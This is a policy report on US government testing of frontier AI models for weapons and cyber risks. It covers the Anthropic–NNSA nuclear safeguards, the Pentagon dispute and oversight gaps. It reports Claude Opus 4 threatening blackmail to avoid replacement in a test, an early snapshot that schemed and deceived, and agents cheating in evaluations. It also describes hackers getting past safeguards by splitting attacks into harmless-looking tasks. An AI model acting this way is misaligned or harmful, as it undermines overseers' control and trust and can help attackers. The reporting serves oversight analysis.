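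One difficulty for this argument is that much of the relevant information is already public. According to Princeton CITP, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government classified his work. A model trained on similar sources would have the same information to work from, though a paper design doesn't prove that a bomb would work. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, add that developers have commercial reasons to make models good at all of mathematics, coding and science. They think a model built for spreadsheets or drug discovery therefore also gains some competence in the geometry of explosives.

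The claim that missing training data would limit models has held up poorly as a general forecast. Models went from solving under half of one set of public hacking challenges in late 2024 to completing every task in a similar set by April 2026. But hacking is easier for models to learn because the internet is full of code and a model can test an attack by running it. Bomb design has neither advantage, so the argument is still plausible there.

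Anthropic's answer is mostly about timing. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company argues that it has to watch dangerous technical knowledge closely as models become more capable, which means building safeguards before anyone has proved they are needed. In 2023 it had warned that models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, and in October 2024 it wrote that those risks were substantially closer. The forecast has held up well for cyber and fairly well for biology, but nobody outside the partnership can tell whether it has held up for nuclear weapons.

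Khlaaf and colleagues think precaution takes up attention as well as developers' staff time. They argue that the fixation on CBRN has crowded out debate about AI that armies already use for surveillance and choosing targets, and about the personal data in commercial models that could serve the same purposes. This is a serious complaint about priorities, but it does not show that the nuclear risk is small.

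### What a chatbot cannot supply

Even perfect instructions leave out most of what a nuclear weapon requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) consider a modern weapon likely to be beyond any non-state group. Such a group might manage a crude device using information that is already public, so the main bottleneck is nuclear material. International rules give the strictest protection to 2 kilograms or more of plutonium, or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Making such material takes large plants that inspectors and satellites have a good chance of detecting, and stealing it means getting past armed guards. The group would also need people who can machine the parts and handle the explosives, skills learned largely through practice.

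If the design of a crude nuclear device is public, a chatbot that explains it adds little. But that also makes the security of nuclear sites more important, and AI might help someone attack one. Case Lackner and Kara's paper grew out of meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts in July and October 2025. The participants generally agreed that models would help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. A model could look for a weak point at a particular site by combining licensing documents, environmental studies and court records, far more material than most people could read. It might also guess what the redacted passages contained.

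Some of the experts doubted how much of this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data, and an attacker would probably still have to get inside the best-protected sites. But the Frontier Model Forum, which paid for the workshops, warns in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that new capabilities may let malicious actors overcome physical and logistical barriers as well as technical ones.

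These findings weaken one argument for secrecy. Case Lackner and Kara point out that developers and nuclear experts can make significant progress on site security without discussing how a bomb works. Much of the risk to sites could therefore be tested, and perhaps reported, without Restricted Data. NNSA has not published its list of warning signs, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's classifier screens for this kind of planning or mainly for questions about weapon design.

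Governments face lower barriers than terrorists because they can build plants and hire physicists. Allison and Herzog accept that producing nuclear material is the step inspectors can see, but they expect AI to reduce the need for practical experience in the other steps. Montgomery, a more optimistic scholar, argued that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it.

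Allison and Herzog express the contest as a simple difference, RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), where *P* is a proliferator's ability to hide a programme at time *t* and *D* is the world's ability to detect one. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives an index of −30 and puts detection ahead. If *D* stayed constant, *P* would match it on reaching two and a half times its starting value. The starting values reflect expert consensus, not measurements, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction. Their argument also supports worrying about AI more than it supports relying on a partnership with one American developer, because a government could download an open model and question it in private.

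The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) concludes that in the nuclear and radiological field AI "may not currently enable weapon construction", but could help with choosing targets, delivering weapons and predicting their effects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, funded the work, so this cautious assessment is hard to attribute to industry money.

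### Biology and cyberattacks

The physical barriers are lower in biology. Microbes reproduce, so an attacker can grow what they need from a small sample instead of obtaining kilograms of guarded material, and much of the equipment is common in laboratories. The evidence that models help is also stronger. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, for example, Claude Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon.

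In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on transcripts from scientists who had tested public chatbots. According to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the models described how to acquire genetic material, assemble pathogens, spread them in public places and, in some cases, avoid detection. The companies replied that their safeguards were improving and that the answers did not contain enough information to cause real harm. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) adds that experts thought an attack would take significant expertise, and that some scientists feared tighter restrictions would slow drug discovery.

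Neither piece of evidence covers the laboratory work. The trial measured written plans. The transcripts show what experts who know what to ask can get from models, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists similarly judges that AI lowers the informational barriers in biology while the experimental barriers remain significant. That leaves some room for scepticism, but much less than in the nuclear field, because laboratory skill is easier to acquire than plutonium.

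Cyberattacks face almost no physical barrier, because the weapon is software that a model can write, run and correct. The Federation concludes that sophisticated cyber operations have become easier to conduct, and an article in War on the Rocks describes how the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos spurred the national-security community to act in 2026 and led to new government directives. The evidence includes real cases as well as tests. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions findings by cybersecurity researchers that people had used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to create malware, and to steal Mexican government data.

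The technical sceptics are most persuasive about nuclear weapons, where developers most need the government's help, and least persuasive about hacking.

### Secrets and safety thresholds in company hands

Khlaaf's view that data determines what a model can do also explains why she objects to giving AI companies nuclear information. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, warns that company control of sensitive nuclear data could contribute to proliferation, partly because attackers can trick models into revealing what they have learned. It cites Microsoft's proposals for using AI in reactor licensing and OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security. It argues that the OpenAI partnership would require disclosing secrets, either in training or in users' questions.

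This objection applies less to Anthropic's work with NNSA, because the two sides took some care to keep Restricted Data away from the company. It is stronger where a laboratory wants a model to do weapons work, because the model can be of little use there without sensitive information.

AI companies also set their own limits for acceptable risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and believed that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risk and let society decide whether to accept it. AI developers both assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, and their thresholds seldom include a number that anyone could check.

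Khlaaf and Myers West also print a scale from safety engineering. A protective system at the highest level fails between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed, and one at the lowest level fails between 1% and 10% of the time. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts in its August 2025 test, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the classifier is only one of several safeguards, and because an attacker can rephrase a question until it gets through, whereas a mechanical fault does not adapt to get past a protective system.

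Government testing partly addresses the complaint, since NNSA has no product to sell, but Anthropic still decides how to respond to the results. Khlaaf and Myers West want the public and its representatives to set the limits, which is an argument for legislation rather than for ignoring the danger.

### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on October 14 by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending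 rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described Anthropic as closely aligned with the administration in many areas. A week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published a long statement against what he called inaccurate claims. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei sided with Vice President Vance on the need to maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Nearly everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, whose firm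 has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys", and Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, endorsed Sacks.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53. But the July 2026 FRONTIER bill reserved its heaviest duties for the largest developers, and a company using regulation to crush startups would want rules that fall on startups. There is somewhat better evidence for a different kind of regulatory capture, in which a large company seeks mild federal rules. OpenAI's 2025 request to California fits that description, and critics say Anthropic's 2026 draft bill does too. Voluntary partnerships would suit that strategy well.

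Sacks was attacking state regulation and said little about security testing, which his administration had recommended in its AI Action Plan that July. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write the plan, joined the attack by denouncing an "AI safety industrial complex". So officials could evidently distrust the people giving the warnings and still want the models tested.

Khlaaf, too, has called claims that AI will wipe out humanity "fear-mongering", according to a September 2026 entry in the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage. But she draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. In an opinion article that month, she argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do.

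### Security work as a selling point

Testing its models with a weapons agency gives a company credibility that advertising can't. Officials choosing an AI supplier may reasonably take the partnership as a sign of competence and trustworthiness, even though the agency has not endorsed the product. Anthropic's testing and its government sales were closely connected, because the nuclear pilot relied on the same Amazon partnership that was preparing Claude for government customers. Nolan notes that when Sacks denied targeting the company, he cited the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use.

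Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presents the classifier as proof of "the power of public-private partnerships". The language is promotional, but the company also offered the method to its competitors, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted the safeguard mainly as a commercial advantage. The partnership also did not win Anthropic lasting favour, as its conflict with the Pentagon in 2026 showed.

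A commercial motive can also push a company to make its models safer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from the premise that firms' incentives will affect how well the country limits misuse and keeps AI systems controllable, and examines how to align those incentives with national security. A developer whose customers include the government has a lot to lose if its model helps someone build a weapon, but it also has a reason to keep quiet about a result that might alarm those customers.

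The same suspicion arose over a model that Anthropic withheld from public release. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf objects that the company gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She adds that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the company's claims while serving its "safety first" image. Another expert quoted there, Ajder, found the claims substantial and rejected the idea that they were theatre. In cybersecurity, at least, later evidence can settle such a dispute by showing whether the software flaws a model found are real.

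### Nuclear results that neither side can use

Nuclear testing offers no such check, so Anthropic can't answer its critics with NNSA's findings, and Khlaaf can't show that NNSA found nothing. Writing about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West warned that corporate secrecy and military classification together keep outsiders from examining the systems. The nuclear partnership combines the same two kinds of secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists describes a related problem of "unverifiable assurances" in military AI, where a company may overstate its systems' capabilities to attract investment, or a government may understate them to keep an advantage.

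A useful test would measure whether people using Claude reach correct, weapon-relevant answers that they could not have found in open sources in the same time. NNSA has the staff to run one. A negative result would support Khlaaf, at least for the model tested. A positive result would refute the claim that models lack the knowledge, but an attacker would still need scarce nuclear material. Cleared scientists with no stake in Anthropic or in NNSA's programme could review the results and publish a short unclassified verdict, if the verdict itself revealed nothing sensitive. No such review appears in the public accounts of the partnership.

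## Which findings the channel covered in 2025 and which it left out

In 2025 federal agencies examined at least one company's models for each of the main weapons risks and for cyber risks, but no agency had the task of receiving misalignment findings. Supporters of the partnerships mostly think of weapons and hacking, while many critics also worry about models that deceive their developers, so they disagree partly about coverage.

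A gap in the public record can mean that nobody did the work or that nobody published it. For example, NNSA tested Claude and the results are secret, but there is no sign that any US agency examined Claude's willingness to blackmail people. The last column of the table separates unpublished work from work that apparently nobody was required to do.

| Finding | Who received it in 2025 | What is publicly known to have followed | What was missing |
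|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | Anthropic ran a classifier on part of Claude's traffic | Unpublished: NNSA's results. Unknown: whether it tested other companies' models |
| Chemical | CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic used their analysis to inform its own view | Unpublished: the analysis. Not done: tests by Anthropic itself, as of May |
| Biological | CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards and fixed flaws in them | Unpublished: CAISI's capability results. Not assigned: any federal decision on the safeguards |
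| Cyber, found in tests | CAISI | OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Unpublished: CAISI's capability results |
| Cyber, found in real attacks | Authorities that Anthropic did not name | Anthropic banned accounts and published a report, and a House committee held a hearing | Unpublished: which agencies knew, and when. Apparently absent: a standing channel for such reports |
| Misalignment | No agency had this task | Anthropic published its results and trained the model further | Not assigned: responsibility for judging the finding or checking the fix |

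### Stronger biological safeguards in May and July

The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) that led to stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was ambiguous. In a trial of weapon planning, the company treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times as a significant added risk. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for people without it, an improvement of 2.53 times. An average of 70% would have passed the lower threshold, and in groups of 8 to 10 people a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the average of people without the model.

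The US and British institutes jointly tested the model for CBRN, cyber and autonomous capabilities before its release. Anthropic also promised to give both institutes a lightly redacted copy of its capabilities report, the internal assessment that went to its chief executive and board. This is the clearest known case from 2025 of a developer's own dangerous-capability finding going to a federal office, and it came four months after the legal duty to report had ended. But Anthropic wrote that the institutes "will" receive the report, so it may have arrived after the launch.

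OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on July 17, OpenAI treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and called the decision precautionary. It also lists the nonprofit SecureBio as an outside tester of the model's biological abilities.

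Among government testers, UK AISI had the best-documented role in the release of ChatGPT Agent. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on the system and that OpenAI patched them all before launch. CAISI's documented work on the product concerned computer security, and OpenAI does not say whether CAISI's separate chemical and biological evaluations included it.

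The US government therefore tested at least one of the two models for biological risk and helped test the classifiers that protect Claude. Neither company describes a federal agency helping to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards or how strict they should be. Officials may have used the results in other ways, such as in classified threat assessments or advice to health agencies. They would have had little reason to announce this, so their silence is only weak evidence that they did nothing.

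The companies also chose which weapons the safeguards covered. Anthropic's threshold applied to all CBRN weapons, though *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, quotes the company as saying that the new measures focused at first "exclusively on biological weapons", which it believed accounted for most of the risk. That may well have been the right priority, but a testing partner could only advise on it, while a regulator could have asked Anthropic to defend it.

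### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers chose about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data, while the hackers made decisions at perhaps four to six points per target. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing defences.

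Anthropic investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities". Its full report adds that it notified industry partners. Neither account names the authorities. Some may have been foreign, because Anthropic later told Congress that the targets were foreign governments and global companies.

At a House hearing on December 17, three months after the attack was discovered, Congress could not find out from Anthropic's own witness who had been told about it. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows Representative Dale Strong asking how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see of such incidents. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, replied that he was not familiar with their visibility. Another member, Josh Brecheen, asked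 which part of the department he should thank for working with the company, and Graham offered to follow up. Graham's team tests models, and a different team investigated the attack, so his answers are poor evidence that nobody informed CISA.

Graham said the industry partners included other frontier developers that had agreements with Anthropic to share information about threats. The technical signs of the attack therefore had a known route to competitors, but the route to the government is much less clear.

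CAISI's agreement was not designed for this kind of finding. Anthropic described it as a voluntary, unpaid partnership for pre-deployment testing in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) that it filed for the hearing. Better testing before release would not necessarily have revealed the campaign either. In May, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no catastrophically risky cyber abilities, and Claude Opus 4 had solved two of the four challenges that most closely resembled a real network attack. That conclusion may have been correct, given how few of the intrusions succeeded. Learning what a determined group does with a model requires monitoring real traffic, because tests measure only what the model can do in a laboratory.

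Less than two weeks after the report became public, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced the hearing in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urging him to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies. Friedman (2025) covered their letter on December 4 in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*.

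At the hearing, Graham asked for stronger channels for developers and the government to share signs of misuse, like those that already exist for power, finance and other critical sectors. His request suggests that no adequate channel existed. CISA was also poorly placed to run one, since it had lost hundreds of employees that year, according to Representative Bennie Thompson. In June 2026, the White House ordered a similar Treasury-led clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

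Supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly point out that Anthropic found the campaign, stopped it and published an embarrassing account of its own product, though no federal law required it to. Publication also helped to get the facts right. Anthropic first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. But every step depended on one company's choices, and if a developer had quietly banned the accounts instead, Congress would have had no basis for a hearing.

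### Blackmail in a test, and the limits of CAISI's remit

Anthropic's May 2025 system card also contained a misalignment finding. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and did so more often when they implied different values.

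The test gives little evidence of how often a model would behave this way at work, because Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred to email pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found no consistent hidden goals and judged that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often, in situations where deception would help it, that it advised against deploying the snapshot either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions and trained the model further. Based on its own tests, Anthropic believed the final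 version behaved about as well as other released models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version.

No security agency was responsible for receiving either result. The closest assignment was in the 2024 memorandum, which gave CAISI responsibility for "system autonomy", and CAISI did test Claude Opus 4's autonomous capabilities before its release. But autonomy tests measure whether a model can complete long tasks without help. A model could do well on them and never threaten anyone, so they don't show whether it tends to resort to blackmail when it has the means.

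The Commerce Department dropped autonomy from the office's named priorities in June 2025. NIST's website for the office's successor, CAISI, still lists only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable" risks and does not mention loss of control. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack.

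The remit allows staff to study misalignment if they choose to. A separate line lets the centre assess the capabilities of American systems in general, and its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a milder form of the same problem. But the remit does not assign this work to anyone, so no official has failed in a duty if a developer's evidence of deception goes unread.

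Agencies hold secrets about weapons but have no comparable advantage in judging whether a model is honest. That is a better reason to treat findings about weapons and honesty differently than whether a finding is "demonstrable", because both kinds come from artificial tests. Nobody has made a real weapon in a biological trial, and the blackmail in Anthropic's test had no real victim.

An agency could still have been useful without secret information. It could have repeated Apollo's tests on the final model, or run the blackmail scenario on every major developer's models and compared the results. UK AISI seems to have such a broader role. The contents list of a later Anthropic system card puts UK AISI's testing outside the chapter on catastrophic risks, next to the section on model welfare, while CAISI appears under red teaming for biological weapons.

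In other cases there may have been no finding to send. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's July release, observed that the company had said nothing about misalignment. OpenAI may not have looked, or it may have looked and kept the results to itself. An agency that had not been tasked with asking would have known no more than the commentator.

### Who examined misalignment instead

Anthropic itself did most of this work on Claude Opus 4 and hired Apollo to look for anything its staff might have missed. Anthropic called its assessment a pilot, the first it had done for a new model. Its staff interviewed the model, put it in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and reviewed how it had behaved during training.

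Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deployment in its system card, so the public has learned more about Claude from this private contractor than from NNSA. Apollo also said it did not think the early version was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. This offers limited reassurance because it depends on the model remaining too weak to cause such harm.

A hired assessor can embarrass a company by publishing its findings, if the company allows it. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Apollo could insist on testing the final version or hold back the release, and CAISI's testers had no power over releases either.

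The federal government had no formal role in this arrangement. Officials could read what Anthropic published, but no agency was clearly responsible for deciding how to respond.

### Developers and models outside the agreements

Coverage also depended on which company had built the model. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced testing agreements with CAISI before 2026. NIST's May 2026 announcement probably means that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, in which case none of the three had a known agreement in 2025. NIST did not name Meta in either announcement. Any of these four companies may have shared models informally. Google and Microsoft have long worked with federal agencies on cybersecurity, but that work need not involve giving the agencies unreleased models to test.

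xAI shows how hard it is to tell missing work from unpublished work. When the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card or safety results, researchers at competing developers called its conduct irresponsible and reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, Transformer reported. If he was right, the work existed and only publication was lacking. But no outsider could check, and it is unknown whether any federal agency saw the results.

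Developers outside the agreements still had some access to common standards. For instance, Anthropic notes that the major developers share a virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. Experts average 22.1% on it, and by May 2025 even Anthropic's previous model had scored higher than that. Sharing a test helps companies measure the same thing, but it does not oblige them to report their models' results to the government or to one another.

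A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign by monitoring its own servers and banning accounts, but a group that had downloaded an open model could have run the same operation on its own machines without anyone seeing the requests. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, but it was less common. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after anyone could download them, and Meta, the best-known American developer of open models at the time, had no announced agreement.

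The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release, which leaves it unclear whether they covered models that a company never releases and uses only for its own research. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated some leading models that were still unreleased, but these may have been awaiting launch or may have been meant to stay in-house.

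For weapons, the gap in coverage of internal models is fairly small as long as the company guards the model well, because only its employees can ask it for help. The gap is larger for misalignment, because a model that works on a developer's own code and servers is well placed to cause trouble if it deceives its operators, even if it is never released. This is presumably why Apollo advised against even internal use of the early Claude snapshot. No agency was responsible for misalignment, and none had a clear right to see internal models. Some bills introduced in 2026 would close the gap on internal models by requiring tests or reports before internal use.

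### What Congress, the states and the public could learn

Members of Congress learned about the espionage campaign much as the public did, from Anthropic's published report. The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2025) letter to the company and the letter from Senators Hassan and Ernst both rely on that report. The intelligence committees may have heard earlier in secret briefings, which would not appear in the public record. But the members who questioned Graham were on the committee that oversees CISA, and they plainly did not know which agencies had been involved.

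By 2026 developers were briefing Congress behind closed doors. CyberScoop described one such meeting with Anthropic about its Mythos model, which followed another that Anthropic and OpenAI held for the House Homeland Security Committee. Members asked whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood. These briefings inform lawmakers and let companies discuss sensitive results frankly, but the companies choose much of the material, and members may not be able to cite it in public debate.

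The states had no part in the federal agreements, so a governor or state health department could learn only what a company or agency chose to release. California's reporting law was not yet in force, and federal policy was moving against state regulation. At the December hearing, Representative LaMonica McIver said a new executive order was intended to overturn state AI rules that the administration considered burdensome.

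How much the public could learn about a risk had almost no relation to how closely the government was involved. The scores from Anthropic's biological trial, the phases of the espionage campaign, the 84% blackmail rate and Apollo's advice against deployment were all public. The least is known about nuclear risk, which a federal agency tested with specialists no company could match. Almost as little is known about CAISI's 2025 findings on the chemical and biological capabilities of American models. A reader relying only on published findings would wrongly conclude that the government had ignored nuclear weapons and that misalignment had received the most official attention.

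## Whether voluntary cooperation holds under political and technical pressure

The secrecy around NNSA's nuclear tests also makes it hard to tell whether they continued through 2026. The partnership is voluntary, and before that year neither side had much reason to leave. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Commerce Department later renewed its testing agreement with Anthropic and announced new ones with three other developers. Then in June the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks.

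### A quarrel over military use

The dispute was about military use of Claude, not testing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

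Trump issued his order about an hour before the deadline and gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. Soon after, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those limits sound much like Anthropic's, so the dispute may have been largely about who gets to enforce them.

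### Whether the nuclear testing stopped

An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology, as the president had directed. The statement left open what would happen to the nuclear tests, and it is not publicly known whether NNSA stopped testing Claude, continued, or paused and later resumed.

The order could easily have covered the tests, because NNSA's scientists had to run Claude to question it. But the order was presumably meant to stop agencies from depending on Anthropic, and testing a model for dangers does not involve the same kind of dependence. In May, a Commerce Department spokesperson described its testing partnership with Anthropic as ongoing, so the department either drew this distinction or found another reason to continue. It may not have needed an exception, because agencies were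 still within their six-month phase-out, but renegotiating an agreement it expected to abandon in August would have been odd. Commerce's example makes a complete break at NNSA somewhat less likely, but it does not show what the Energy Department decided.

Anthropic's system cards don't settle the question either. By April, their weapons assessments no longer covered nuclear risk. That would be consistent with the tests having ended, but the company had also removed nuclear weapons from its risk thresholds in February, which could explain the change by itself.

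NNSA also lost its formal assignment on June 5, when Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum. It had started testing Claude without a formal assignment, so it could continue, but no published presidential document now required it to.

If the tests had stopped, the classifier could have kept running, because Anthropic already had NNSA's list of warning signs and screened conversations with its own software. The company would have lost NNSA's examination of each new model and any updates to the list, and the law on Restricted Data would have kept it from replacing either on its own. Outsiders might not have noticed, since neither side published the results.

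Hegseth wrote in his announcement that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have included Amazon, whose cloud service the nuclear pilot had relied on. The formal decision on March 3 was narrower and concerned the use of Claude in the Pentagon's own systems. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

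### Two courts and a divided administration

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal district judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against the company and upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

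Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the department had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

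The ruling is awkward for security partnerships because a safeguard is also a change that stops a model from doing something. Government testers spent much of 2025 helping Anthropic make Claude refuse more reliably. A court would probably distinguish between blocking a terrorist's question about pathogens and blocking a lawful military order. But a developer that works with both government testers and the military now has to consider how one might view a safeguard that the other helped build.

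Both cases concerned the Pentagon's designations. It is less clear how far the rulings affected the president's order to all agencies, which NNSA cited as the reason for its review.

Senior officials also disagreed in public about whether they could trust Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had done what the administration asked. The next day, Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, as Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026). Curi adds that personality differences with Amodei had worsened the clash, and that Anthropic had given another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House.

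This split affects testing because the testing offices belong to different departments. CAISI is part of Commerce, which was friendly to Anthropic by September. NNSA is part of Energy, whose position was unclear. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that the supply chain dispute had cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had ever trained. Trump had just put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were dangerously good at hacking. The agency's testers may have kept their access.

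### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, created a review of AI models' cyber capabilities. As the White House designed it, the review has four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests and choose a threshold of advanced cyber capability.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass it and are therefore covered frontier models. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
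3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum and come before release to selected partners, which may happen well before public release. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The shorter period burdens developers less but leaves testers little time to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model.

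Developers that refuse to provide access can still be assessed without their consent. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. In practice, the NSA would still need a company's help to test an unreleased model, so without consent it can do little more than label models it can already use.

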